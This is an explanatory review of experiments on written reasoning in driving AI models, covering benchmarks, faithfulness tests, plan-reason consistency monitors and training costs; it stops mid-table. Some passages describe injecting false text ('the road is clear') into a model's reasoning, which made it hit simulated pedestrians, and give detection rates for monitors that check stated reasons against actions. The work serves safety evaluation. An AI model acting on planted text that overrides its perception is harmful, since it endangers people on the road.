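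## Controlled comparisons: driving with and without written reasoning

To test whether written reasoning helps a driving VLA, researchers have either taken a model trained to write reasons and had it skip them while driving, or compared models trained with and without reasons. The results conflict. SimLingo drove slightly better in simulation when it skipped the text, while training on reasons brought Alpamayo-R1's plans up to 12% closer to the human driver's.

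### The same model with and without text

SimLingo normally writes a short text about the scene before it plans a path, but it can also plan without the text. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two modes in *BLUE* by running the same network, with the same parameters, on all 220 Bench2Drive routes several times in each mode. They called text helpful on a route if it raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points, and harmful if it lowered the rate by more than 10.

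Overall, SimLingo succeeded on 66.9% of routes when it generated text on nearly every frame and on 69.6% when it generated none. Text helped on 14.5% of routes, hurt on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the other 61.8%. The CARLA simulator normally pauses while a model computes, so the delay from generating text probably doesn't explain the lower success rate.

Harmful routes also outnumbered helpful ones when Ling and colleagues retrained SimLingo on shorter texts (25.5% against 21.8%) and on Chinese translations (23.2% against 18.6%). CriticVLA, the model from *Judge, Then Drive*, plans a rough path and then uses language to criticize and refine it. It also had more harmful routes than helpful ones (28.2% against 19.5%).

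These shares probably overstate how often text matters, because success on a route varies from run to run even when nothing about the model changes. Suppose SimLingo completes a route 90% of the time in either mode, and each mode gets five runs, as in Ling and colleagues' training data collection. The two modes will then have different success counts 54% of the time by chance. A single extra failure creates a gap of 20 percentage points, enough to label the route helpful or harmful.

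Ling and colleagues also used a sign test, which gave similar shares but has the same weakness. It compares each run that used text with each run that did not, and treats the 25 pairs as independent. If all five runs with text succeed and four of the five without it do, five pairs favour text and none go against it, which is enough for a significant result (p = 0.03).

### A gate that decides when to write

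Better evidence that the effect is partly real comes from a small network, or gate, that Ling and colleagues trained to predict when SimLingo should write:

1. They ran SimLingo on about 400 separate training routes, five times with text and five times without.
2. They labelled a route "write" if text raised its success rate by more than 10 percentage points.
3. Within those routes, they marked the stretches where the two modes drove most differently.
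4. They trained the gate to predict the labels from 896 numbers that SimLingo has already computed at the moment before it would start writing.

SimLingo's parameters stayed frozen, and the gate has only about 110,000 parameters. For each frame, the gate outputs a score between 0 and 1, and SimLingo writes its reasoning only if the score is above 0.66.

| When SimLingo writes | Frames with text | Success rate |
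|---|---|---|
| Nearly always | about 100% | 66.9% |
| Never | 0% | 69.6% |
| On random frames | 50% | 71.0% |
| When the scene looks complex | 17% | 71.4% |
| Above a certain speed | 30% | 71.8% |
| When its own gate chooses | 21% | 76.2% |

The gate raised SimLingo's success rate by 8.9 points over the published 67.3%. The gate also made the model 2.54 times as fast, cutting the average time per frame from 1,397 to 550 milliseconds. On the longer routes of Longest6 v2, the driving score rose from 22 to 36.

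Only part of the gain on Bench2Drive comes from choosing the right frames. Never writing out reasoning works better than always doing so, and writing on a random half of the frames works better still. The gate beats the best simple rule by 4.4 points, or about ten routes. But that lead is unlikely to be luck, because the gate was tested on different routes from the ones it learned from. SimLingo's internal state evidently contains some information about whether writing will help.

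Ling and colleagues also calculated that an oracle picking the better mode for each whole route after seeing the results would reach 78.4%. They call this a conservative estimate of the possible gain, since a gate can also switch modes within a route. However, the oracle also benefits from lucky runs. If both modes complete a route half of the time and each gets one run, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. The possible gain could therefore be larger or smaller than the oracle suggests.

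The gates transfer poorly between models. SimLingo succeeded on 71.6% of routes with CriticVLA's gate, about the same as when it wrote at random. CriticVLA succeeded on 76.0% with its own gate, 73.1% with SimLingo's and 73.3% with no gate. Whether text helps therefore depends heavily on the model, so a developer can't make one list of situations in which every model should write.

Some models learn to reason mainly in difficult scenes. AutoVLA, for example, uses reinforcement learning to reduce reasoning in straightforward ones. In *AdaThinkDrive* (2025), a reward for choosing well between reasoning first and answering directly raised the model's NAVSIM score to 90.3. Luo and colleagues, who favour latent reasoning, cite both models as evidence that written reasoning can make planning worse in some scenes.

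Ling and colleagues argue that complexity is the wrong signal for deciding when to reason, because their complexity-based gate did no better than the simple rules. But their measure of complexity was crude, combining the weather, traffic flow and number of events over a whole route with hand-set weights. AdaThinkDrive learns when to reason through rewards and may use a more useful signal.

Ling and colleagues also tested their method on NAVSIM with ReCogDrive, which scored 84.1 with text, 86.0 without and 87.0 with a gate. These results are weaker evidence about the effect of text than the SimLingo results, because ReCogDrive's two modes produce the path differently. The language model writes the path as text when text is on, but a separate planner calculates it from the language model's internal features when text is off. The score without text may therefore be higher because the separate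 planner is better.

### Training without any reasons

NORD was trained without written reasoning, unlike SimLingo, which learned from text even though it can skip generating it when driving. Rawal and colleagues fine-tuned NORD's 3-billion-parameter backbone on 80,000 NAVSIM samples, and this first version scored 76.66. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the score only to 77.18.

AutoVLA, which was trained on reasoning data, scored 89.1 after gaining about 9% from GRPO. From these results alone, one might conclude that a model needs reasoning data to plan well or to benefit from reinforcement learning.

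Rawal and colleagues instead went back to the first version and trained it with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. The retrained model scored 85.62. To find out why the division mattered so much, they had the model propose eight paths for each training scene. In most scenes the average score was between 0.2 and 0.65, because some paths were good while others crashed or left the road. GRPO's division gives these mixed scenes relatively little weight. Under GRPO, the model got better at scenes it could already handle but hardly improved on the mixed ones. Under Dr. GRPO, it also improved on the mixed scenes and learned sharp turns and lane changes.

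The failed run and the successful run started from the same model, and neither used reasoning data, so the lack of that data can't explain why the first run failed. Changing the training method closed 8.4 points of the 11.9-point gap between the GRPO version and AutoVLA.

The remaining 3.5 points could come from reasoning, from AutoVLA's larger training set of more than 212,000 samples, or from its twelve input images per plan, compared with NORD's three. Rawal and colleagues did not train a version of NORD with reasoning, and they acknowledge that language-based reasoning may still benefit driving models.

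Results on the Waymo end-to-end dataset are similarly mixed. NORD's rater feedback score was 7.709, higher than AutoVLA's 7.556. Poutine, which writes out its reasoning as AutoVLA does, scored 7.986 but was trained on 17 times as much data.

In 2025, Song, Huai and colleagues went further and proposed that reasoning is a by-product of planning and doesn't cause the plan. According to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), they trained their own driving models with and without written reasoning, images and the information given as text in the prompt. Planning stayed strong without the reasoning but got worse without the text in the prompt.

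But planning also stayed strong without the images, much as a "blind" planner had done well on nuScenes. This suggests that the test was too easy to show much about whether reasoning about the road helps.

### What Alpamayo-R1's baseline had in common with it

NVIDIA's evidence for written reasons comes from comparing versions of the same model, which is better controlled than comparing separately built models. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA started with a model that could already plan and fine-tuned several versions of it on the Chain of Causation recordings. The trajectory-only baseline learned only the human drivers' paths. The full version also learned the written reasons and wrote one before each plan. A third version learned short descriptions of the car's actions, called meta-actions, in place of reasons.

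The baseline therefore had the same size, earlier training and fine-tuning recordings as the full model. The figures below are average distances over six seconds between the human's path and the closest of six proposed paths.

| Scenes | Parameters | Path only | Meta-actions | Written reasons | Gain from reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no route given | 0.5 billion | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m | 1.6% |
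| Ordinary, no route given | 3 billion | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m | 7.0% |
| Ordinary, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m | 4.8% |
| Hard, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m | 12.7% |

The headline 12% gain is for the hard scenes. Meta-actions alone produced about half of that gain, without any explanation of why the car should act that way.

Counting only the best of six paths may also favour the model that writes out its reasoning. Six different reasons can lead to six different manoeuvres, which makes it more likely that one is close to what the human did. A car can follow only one path, and NVIDIA doesn't report the error for a single path in this comparison.

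NVIDIA also ran the baseline and the full model in AlpaSim, on 75 difficult scenes and without route information. The car left the road in 17% (± 3) of scenes with the baseline and 11% (± 2) with the full model, which is the reported 35% reduction. That is about 13 scenes against 8, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. There was little sign of fewer conflicts with other road users. Close encounters fell from 4% (± 3) to 3% (± 2), well within the error, and a score that counts only the close encounters for which the car was responsible went from 0.86 to 0.87.

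### Text as short as an action

If meta-actions provide half of the benefit, a model may not need to write full sentences. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared four output formats using the same family of backbones at three sizes. Before the path, the model wrote either nothing, free-form reasoning, reasoning in fixed stages, or a single meta-action for the next five seconds, with one part for speed and one for steering. A program can derive the meta-action from a recorded drive, so this format needs no human labels.

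Zheng and colleagues tested the models on difficult scenes from the Waymo end-to-end dataset and measured the distance between the planned position and the human driver's position after five seconds.

| Parameters | No text | Free-form reasoning | Staged reasoning | One meta-action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4.02 m | 3.93 m | 3.88 m | 3.62 m |
| 4 billion | 3.64 m | 3.57 m | 3.54 m | 3.49 m |
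| 9 billion | 3.62 m | 3.52 m | 3.50 m | 3.49 m |

Every kind of text reduced the error at every model size, but free-form reasoning reduced it by only 7 to 10 centimetres, compared with 38 centimetres for moving from 2 to 4 billion parameters without any text. The meta-action made a large difference only to the smallest model. Some of the smaller gaps may be noise, particularly because Zheng and colleagues used the same scenes to choose each model's best checkpoint.

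They then replaced the text that each model wrote with the correct label for the scene. For the 9-billion-parameter model with staged reasoning, the error fell from 3.50 to 2.29 metres. The model couldn't achieve this on the road, because the labels include a decision derived from what the human driver did next, which is part of the answer. But the result shows that the models plan much better when the text contains the right decision, and that they often fail to write that decision themselves.

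The same problem limits how detailed the meta-actions can usefully be. The training data contain four patterns when there is one speed decision for the whole five seconds, and 221 when there is one for each second. Correct labels helped more when they were finer, but the models predicted the finer labels less reliably, and the advantage disappeared.

After reinforcement learning, DriveMA scored 8.079 on the Waymo dataset, higher than Poutine with its full reasoning. RAP, which Zheng and colleagues list among the non-VLA planners, scored 8.043 on the same dataset and beat DriveMA on NAVSIM, 93.8 to 91.2, so a model evidently doesn't need to write anything to score highly.

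*XCoT-VLA* (2026), from XPeng's Foundation Model Team, describes a model that writes two to six special tokens before planning. For a right turn with a pedestrian nearby, they could stand for "prepare to turn right", "decelerate" and "yield to hazard". The tokens combine an action with its cause, so "hold for a red light" is a different token from "decelerate". The team compared this model with a version that plans directly, one that writes ordinary sentences, and one that uses short labels that don't pair actions with reasons.

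| Average error over six seconds | Path only | Sentences | Short labels | Action-and-reason tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, sideways | 0.26 m | 0.28 m | 0.25 m | 0.22 m |
| Ordinary scenes, forward | 1.65 m | 1.44 m | 1.37 m | 1.32 m |
| Lane changes, sideways | 0.59 m | 0.36 m | 0.33 m | 0.31 m |
| Lane changes, forward | 1.82 m | 1.62 m | 1.55 m | 1.46 m |

The sentences were 40 to 80 tokens long and still did worse than a few short ones. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning helps because each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it plans.

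The improvement in steering looks more reliable than that in speed control. In a separate lane-change test, the action-and-reason tokens reduced the sideways error from 0.59 to 0.49 metres, while the forward error stayed at about 1.8 metres. In a third test, the first method of adding the tokens quadrupled the forward error over two seconds. The team fixed this by processing the tokens and the path in separate parts of each layer, but the forward error over six seconds was still slightly larger than without the tokens.

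The paper warns against comparing the separate lane-change test with the main one because the scenes differ, yet the path-only version has identical results in both, to four decimal places. All the tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether the tokens prevent crashes.

### Why the results disagree

Model size does not consistently explain how much written reasoning helps. SimLingo's backbone has about 1 billion parameters, and a model that small may write poor text. In NVIDIA's tests without a route, the gain from written reasons rose from 1.6% to 7.0% when the model grew from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. But in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, free-form reasoning helped the 9-billion-parameter model about as much as the 2-billion-parameter one.

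The quality of the labels probably matters more. SimLingo learned from texts that described nearby objects, the traffic and the intended manoeuvre in every frame, even when there was nothing to decide. NVIDIA's labels must name a decision and its causes. The XPeng results also suggest that label quality matters, since tokens that paired an action with a reason outperformed labels that did not. However, Zheng and colleagues found that staged reasoning had only a small advantage over free-form reasoning, so a tidier format is not enough if the model still writes the wrong decision.

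NVIDIA's gain may have been largest in difficult scenes because they leave more room for improvement. But Zheng and colleagues tested only on difficult scenes, and full reasoning reduced the error by just 2% to 3%. The gate experiments on SimLingo also suggest that a scene's difficulty doesn't always predict whether text will help. Text might improve some hard manoeuvres and worsen others, so that difficulty is a poor guide to any single case even though the average improves.

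The effect of written reasoning also depends on the type of test. It improved nearly all of the open-loop results from NVIDIA, Zheng and colleagues and XPeng, but it improved some closed-loop results and worsened others. The open-loop comparisons score how closely the model's path matches the human driver's. The developers derived the labels at least partly from that same path, so learning the labels also trains the model for the test.

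### Language in training and language on the road

The experiments also differ in what they switched off. Ling and colleagues removed text only while the car was driving. NVIDIA, Zheng and colleagues and XPeng compared models that had text in training and on the road with models that had it in neither. Let $S_{11}$ be the score of a model that learned from reasons and writes them while driving, $S_{10}$ the score of the same model with the writing turned off, and $S_{00}$ the score of a model that never had reasons. Then

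$$S_{11} - S_{00} = (S_{11} - S_{10}) + (S_{10} - S_{00})$$

Writing out reasons while driving can affect a model's performance, and so can having learned from reasons in training. NVIDIA's 12% figure combines both effects. For SimLingo, writing while driving lowered the success rate by about 2.6 percentage points, but Ling and colleagues had no version trained without language, so the effect of learning from reasons is unknown. None of these experiments measured all three scores needed to separate the effects for one model: trained on reasons and writing them, trained on reasons but not writing them, and trained without them.

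A developer needs to know both effects separately to decide what to put in the car. Suppose that training on reasons raised SimLingo's success rate by 6 points and that writing them while driving lowered it by 2.6. A comparison like NVIDIA's would show only the net gain of 3.4 points, and the developer would probably keep the text, even though turning it off would make the car respond faster and drive better. If the signs were reversed, writing the reasons would improve driving enough to justify the delay, but training on them would make it worse.

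Ling and colleagues' method would make the missing experiment possible on Alpamayo-R1 if the action expert could plan without a written reason, although the model might first need some training to do this. NVIDIA already has the trajectory-only baseline for $S_{00}$.

Even that experiment would measure only the value of written reasons about driving, because all of these models, including NORD and the path-only baselines, start from backbones trained on large amounts of text. Measuring the effect of that earlier training would require a backbone of similar size and visual ability that was never trained on text.

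## Intervention tests: whether the words match the driving

A driving VLA may receive instructions in words and write reasons for its driving. An instruction controls the car if changing the instruction changes what the car does. A written reason explains the car's behaviour only if it describes what determined the path, and a sensible reason that matches the path can still fail to do this. Average scores with and without text can't show whether the instructions control the car or the reasons explain its behaviour, so researchers change the words, or the model's other inputs, and measure the effect on the driving.

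### One scene, two instructions

A car that turns left after the instruction "turn left" may have been about to turn left anyway. *Language2Drive* therefore runs each scene twice from the same starting point, with the same map, traffic and random seed, and changes only the instruction. Each instruction is feasible, but no single drive can satisfy both.

Let $s_{i,0}$ and $s_{i,1}$ be 1 if the model fulfils the respective request in pair $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. Over $N$ pairs, the two scores are

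$$\text{single} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_{i,0}+s_{i,1}}{2}, \qquad \text{paired} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_{i,0}\,s_{i,1}$$

Suppose the requests are "turn left" and "go straight", and the model always turns left. It fulfils only the first request, so its single success is (1 + 0)/2, or 50 out of 100, and its paired success is 1 × 0, or 0. A model that fulfils both requests scores 100 on both measures.

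A program checks whether each run fulfilled its request. For "park in space B204", the car must be inside that space, point the right way and stay there. If the request is to keep to a certain speed along a stretch of road, the car must drive the whole stretch, so stopping early counts as a failure.

The CARLA part of the benchmark has 64 pairs in three wordings each, or 384 runs per model. Some requests ask for one manoeuvre, such as a turn or a lane change. Others ask the car to maintain a speed, keep following a vehicle instead of passing it, find a named road or parking space, or carry out several steps in order. The six main models were Alpamayo 1.5, SimLingo, LMDrive, OneVL, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and Impromptu-VLA.

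Of the successful runs, 93.2% had no successful counterpart. This does not prove that the models ignore their instructions, because nearly all the runs failed. The published rates imply about 118 successes in 2,304 runs. If a model tried to follow every instruction but succeeded only 8% of the time, which is Alpamayo 1.5's rate, and its failures were independent, 92% of its successes would also lack a successful counterpart. Some of the models had also learned to drive from real camera images, so CARLA's graphics may have caused some of the failures.

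Results from scenes in which the model drives well are more informative. The benchmark also tested eight models, including AutoVLA, ReCogDrive and Alpamayo 2 Super, on 30 pairs of requests in AlpaSim's reconstructions of real roads. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 100% on safety there, with no collisions and no leaving the road, and 97 out of 100 for progress, but its paired success was zero. In one scene, it was asked to keep its lane in one run and change to the left lane in the other. It got full marks for progress in both runs, but the lane change failed. Only one of the 240 combinations of model and pair succeeded, in which SimLingo drove at 3 to 7 km/h in one run and 8 to 12 km/h in the other, as requested.

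The open-loop part gives the clearest evidence. For 441 pairs of instructions on the Waymo end-to-end dataset, the two reference paths were on average 3.96 metres apart, but the paths that four models planned moved by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres when the instruction changed. On the same dataset, the 2-billion-parameter DriveMA fulfilled 38% of individual requests but both requests in only 1.2% of pairs. If its successes on the two requests were independent, it would have fulfilled both in about 15% of pairs. The much lower actual rate suggests that the model plans much the same path whatever the instruction, and succeeds when the request happens to match that path.

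The wording of a request also affects whether a model carries it out. In CARLA, no model completed both halves of a pair in all three wordings. SimLingo fulfilled 15 different requests in at least one wording, but failed 9 of them in another wording with the same meaning. None of the 504 runs with requests to visit places in order, use a fallback if a condition held, or return to an earlier place succeeded.

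### Training on instructions

Most of these models had seen few instructions beyond route commands, so one remedy is to train on more varied ones. For *Vega*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to write instructions for about 100,000 NAVSIM scenes. For each scene, it received two seconds of past video and the five seconds that followed, described what the car did, and turned the description into an instruction. Because the model was poor at judging the car's own motion, they also gave it hints from simple rules based on speed, acceleration and turning rate.

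An ordinary VLA trained on these data scored only about 60 on NAVSIM and often failed to follow the instruction. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to how little information a recorded path contains. Their model, Vega, therefore also learns to generate an image of the future scene that fits the instruction and the planned action. In a separate set of training runs, leaving out the image task lowered the NAVSIM score from 77.9 to 51.8. The final model scored 87.9.

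That score is hard to compare with those of other models. Zuo and colleagues also wrote the instructions for the 12,144 test scenes using frames from after the moment of planning, so an instruction may contain information about what the human driver did next. Their evidence that Vega follows instructions is a selection of scenes in which it speeds up, slows down or holds its speed as asked. This is the right kind of test because the scene stays the same while the instruction changes, but Zuo and colleagues give no success rate, and *Language2Drive* did not test Vega.

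### The decoupling hypothesis

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) propose that written reasons are a by-product of planning, an idea they call the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. They built 50,000 training examples from nuPlan, a large dataset of real drives. Each example has camera images and text giving the car's current state, recent positions and navigation goal. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning, with the human driver's future path in its prompt.

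Song and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with different parts missing, and scored their three-second plans.

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, text inputs, written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| Images, text inputs | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| Text inputs only | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Images, reasoning, text inputs without past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.09% |
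| Images, reasoning, no text inputs | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.58% |

A model given only a few lines of numbers, without images or reasoning, planned as well as the complete model. Fine-tuned versions of LLaVA, another vision-language model, gave the same result. Adding GRPO slightly lowered the scores of the model that used reasoning.

The result without images again shows how easy this test is, since a car's current motion largely determines where it will be in three seconds. Song and colleagues' interventions on the trained model are better evidence. They let the model write its reasoning, replaced the overall driving decision in that text with an incompatible one from another scene, and then let it generate the path. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39, so this model's plans hardly depended on the decision it had written. Replacing the images with those of a contradictory scene had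 just as little effect.

Its plans depended heavily on the numbers in its text inputs instead. Song and colleagues added a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's real speed. The end of the planned path moved by an average of 5.9 metres, about twice as far as the false speed would have carried the car. They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's past positions, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the model still wrote correct reasons for the turn in the scene but planned a turn the other way.

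They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a network draws on each part of its input. In the last layer, 27% of the path's attention went to the text inputs, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. These figures fit the hypothesis only loosely. Attention is a poor guide to what determines a path, since the reasoning received 19% of it, yet swapping the decision in the text barely changed the score.

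### Replacing the text in other models

The hypothesis doesn't hold for every driving VLA. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, replaced the written reasoning of ORION and two Alpamayo models during drives in CARLA. For these tests, ORION answered three questions before planning, about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. To check the method, the study first replaced each model's text with an exact copy. The planned path didn't change in any of 24 experiments, so any later effect had to come from the new words.

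| Model | Text inserted on an empty road | Average change in planned forward distance |
|---|---|---|
| ORION, 3 seconds ahead | Its own text from a moment when it braked | −0.44 m |
| ORION, 3 seconds ahead | The same words in random order | −0.43 m |
| ORION, 3 seconds ahead | The word "depicts", repeated | −0.85 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, 2 seconds ahead | A pedestrian ahead | −0.35 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, 2 seconds ahead | A car ahead | −0.39 m |
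| Alpamayo 1.5, 2 seconds ahead | An instruction to accelerate | +0.08 m |

ORION's text affects the car's path, but not through the text's meaning. Scrambling the sentences made no difference, and a meaningless string slowed the car more than the original text did. Of the texts Nguyen and colleagues wrote themselves, only the one about accelerating made ORION brake more than usual.

The meaning of the text affected how Alpamayo 1.5 drove. When researchers kept inserting a sentence about a car ahead, the model's car covered 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than in an ordinary run, although the road was empty. On another route, the model got stuck in all four attempts because it kept writing about obstacles that weren't there, such as speed bumps and animals. When its text was replaced with text about accelerating, it finished the route all four times.

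This influence can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle in the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. Without this text, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time. With it, the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It still stopped for a car that blocked the lane, so the images could override the text, but only when the obstacle was prominent.

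These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real camera images, and a model that has trouble with CARLA's graphics may rely more on its text. The earlier Alpamayo-R1 showed effects three to five times weaker in the open-loop tests. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning used to tie Alpamayo 1.5's text to its actions, but the newer model also has a stronger backbone and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

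### Agreement is not causation

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often the speed change described in the text matched the one the model commanded. ORION's text matched its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation, while the figure for Alpamayo 1.5 fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car. The meaning of ORION's words had no detectable influence on its driving, even though its higher agreement would make its explanations look more trustworthy than Alpamayo 1.5's.

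ORION's text and path agree because both respond to the same images. When a pedestrian appears, the model writes about slowing down and also slows down, but neither has to cause the other. Alpamayo 1.5 scores low partly because it brakes early, so the car is already crawling when the text calls for it to slow down.

An explanation can therefore describe the scene accurately but give the wrong reason for the model's decision. Suppose a car slows down as it approaches a red light and its model outputs "slow down for the red light". The light is red, slowing down is correct, and the path matches the words. But the model may have planned to slow down because the car's recent positions showed that it was already slowing, as Song and colleagues' model probably would have. Such a model might not slow down if the car approached a red light at a steady speed. An explainer that a developer attaches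 after training can also give the wrong reason for a decision.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action. In its strictest form, faithfulness means that the scene can influence the action only by way of the text. For reasoning in one step, their condition becomes

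$$p\big(a \mid do(z = z'),\, o\big) = p(a \mid z')$$

Here $z'$ is text that an experimenter inserts, $a$ is the action and $o$ is what the cameras recorded. Once the text is fixed, the images must have no further effect on the action.

No car should meet this condition completely. A sentence such as "nudge left" doesn't contain enough geometry to steer by, and a car that could use only its own text would have hit the stopped car as well as the pedestrians in Nguyen and colleagues' test. A more realistic aim is for the cause named in the text to be one of the things that change the path.

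Foutter and colleagues prove that a strictly faithful model always produces consistent text and actions. They point out that a model can also be consistent every time without being faithful, if it computes its path without using the text. A consistency test can therefore provide evidence against an explanation but can't confirm it.

An Alpamayo model planned in 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, and an annotator judged whether each text fitted its scene. The training often brought the planned path closer to the human driver's even when the text stayed the same or got worse. This is hard to explain if the path improves because the reasoning does.

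The proposed remedy was a small model, Pinocchio, that checks whether the description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the decision and path follow from the justification. Using its results as a reward in GRPO raised the share of fully consistent outputs on German roads to 61%, from 43% with a reward for path accuracy alone, but the average path error was about 4% larger. In 66 scenes where Google's Gemini had added a hazard such as a fire or a falling cyclist, the driving model trained this way responded correctly in both words and path in about five (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5, so the reported 1.6-fold improvement is a difference of about two scenes.

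### Checking each plan against its reason

When the text and the path conflict, at least one of them is wrong, whether or not one caused the other. A conflict can therefore be a useful warning, even though agreement can't confirm a causal link. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested whether a separate program could detect such conflicts while the car drives.

Researchers collected 150 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim. Annotators first judged the text without looking at the trajectory. They counted a text as reliable if its claims about the scene were correct, the manoeuvre it described was safe and the reason it gave supported that manoeuvre. Fifty texts failed, and 43 of those made a false or unsupported claim about the scene, such as describing a car in the next lane as "directly ahead". Of the 75 texts about staying in the lane, 61 were reliable,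 compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 didn't match the trajectory, so only 74 of the original 150 plans came with a text that was both reliable and consistent with the trajectory. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the rate in ordinary driving could be quite different.

They built three kinds of monitor:

- A rule-based monitor imitates the program that computes Alpamayo-R1's consistency reward.
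- An ego-frame monitor gives the text and the trajectory's coordinates to another AI model, the judge, which scores their consistency from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.
- A lane-aware monitor also tells the judge where the trajectory runs relative to the lane, using a detailed map.

Sideways movement needs to be measured relative to the lane, because coordinates alone can be misleading. In one case the text was "nudge left" around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.6 metres to the right of where the car had been pointing because the road curved right. Relative to the lane, the car had moved left as stated, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

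| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | none | 9 | 13 |
| Ego-frame | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 |

The most accurate monitors may be too slow to keep up with Alpamayo, which produces a plan every tenth of a second in this set-up. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds for a typical check, and Yu and colleagues didn't time Opus 5.5. Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of text, took about 0.1 seconds but raised false alarms for 30% of the consistent plans. Waiting for two alarms in a row to reduce false alarms raised the share of a small Qwen judge's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but it lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

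Inconsistent trajectories were unsafe more often than consistent ones (7 of 26, compared with 2 of 74). The lane-aware monitor with Opus 5.5 flagged all 7, along with 18 safe trajectories. It could not detect the other 2 unsafe trajectories, because in those the car did what the text said. In a further set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, 5 were consistent with their text.

These detection rates also depend on people removing the unreliable texts first. In a car, the monitor would receive the unreliable texts too, and it would pass a plan that faithfully follows a false statement about the road. A developer who wanted to use such a monitor in a safety argument would need a second check on the text itself.

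### Reasons taken from a planner

Explanations written after a drive for use as training data may miss the real cause of the vehicle's motion. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* that the explanations can instead come from the program that chose the path. A rule-based planner decides in explicit steps, which a developer can record as they happen. It finds the vehicle ahead, calculates the gap it needs, rejects unsafe candidate paths, and picks the best of those left.

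Gao and colleagues ran three such planners in simulation:

1. They recorded each planner's internal state as it chose a path: the constraints in force, the candidates, the safety checks and the scores.
2. For each type of scene, they kept the record of whichever planner drove best there.
3. They converted the record into text with four parts, which cover the scene, the constraint, the candidates and the decision.
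4. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to write this text from camera images and then output the planner's path.

The dataset has 77,558 examples from 520 scenes. With three cameras, adding detailed reasons to the same training paths reduced the average path error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26 metres. With eight cameras, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.26 metres. Shorter reasons reduced the error nearly as much, to 0.28 metres with three cameras and 0.27 metres with eight.

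The gains are large, but they come from open-loop tests in simulation where the correct answer is the rule-based planner's own path. Part of the improvement may come from a planner's behaviour being easier to copy when its rules are spelled out. The reasons also can't go beyond what the planners' rules cover.

Gao and colleagues describe the reasoning as tied to the action "by construction". That is true of the planner, because its recorded state determined its path. But the fine-tuned network works differently and, like Alpamayo-R1, could learn the words and the path separately. The main experiments measure path error without changing the text. To test whether the network kept the planner's connection between reason and path, one could replace "the gap ahead is too small" with "the gap ahead is large enough" and check whether the car still slows down.

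## Retraining experiments: the cost of adding an ability

Suppose a developer has a driving VLA that plans well but outputs only trajectories, as NORD does, and wants it to explain its driving too. The developer could retrain the whole model, train small adapters inside it, attach a text generator to it, train a new model that does both jobs, or leave the model alone and have a second one explain its logs. This usually takes little computing compared with building the driving model. The more serious problems are that the new training may make the car drive worse, and that the new text may have little to do with why the car acts as it does.

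### Compute, memory and labels

The figures in this calculation are illustrative. The driving model has 3 billion parameters, and the developer has 100,000 scenes with a written explanation for each. Every scene takes 2,000 tokens of images and text. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For each parameter and token, training takes about two operations to produce the output, two to trace the error back through the layers, and two to work out how the parameter should change. One pass through the data therefore takes 6 × 3 billion × 200 million, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would finish in 2.5 hours.

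Training also needs much more memory than driving does, typically about 16 bytes per parameter. Two bytes hold the parameter, two hold its gradient (the direction in which it should change), four hold a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight hold two running averages that the training program keeps. This model therefore needs 48 GB. The 32-billion-parameter backbone of Alpamayo 2 Super needs 512 GB, or 544 GB with the 2-billion-parameter action expert. With or without the action expert, the developer would need seven 80 GB H100s before storing any intermediate results.

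| Option | Parameters trained | Memory | H100 time per pass | Can the driving change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
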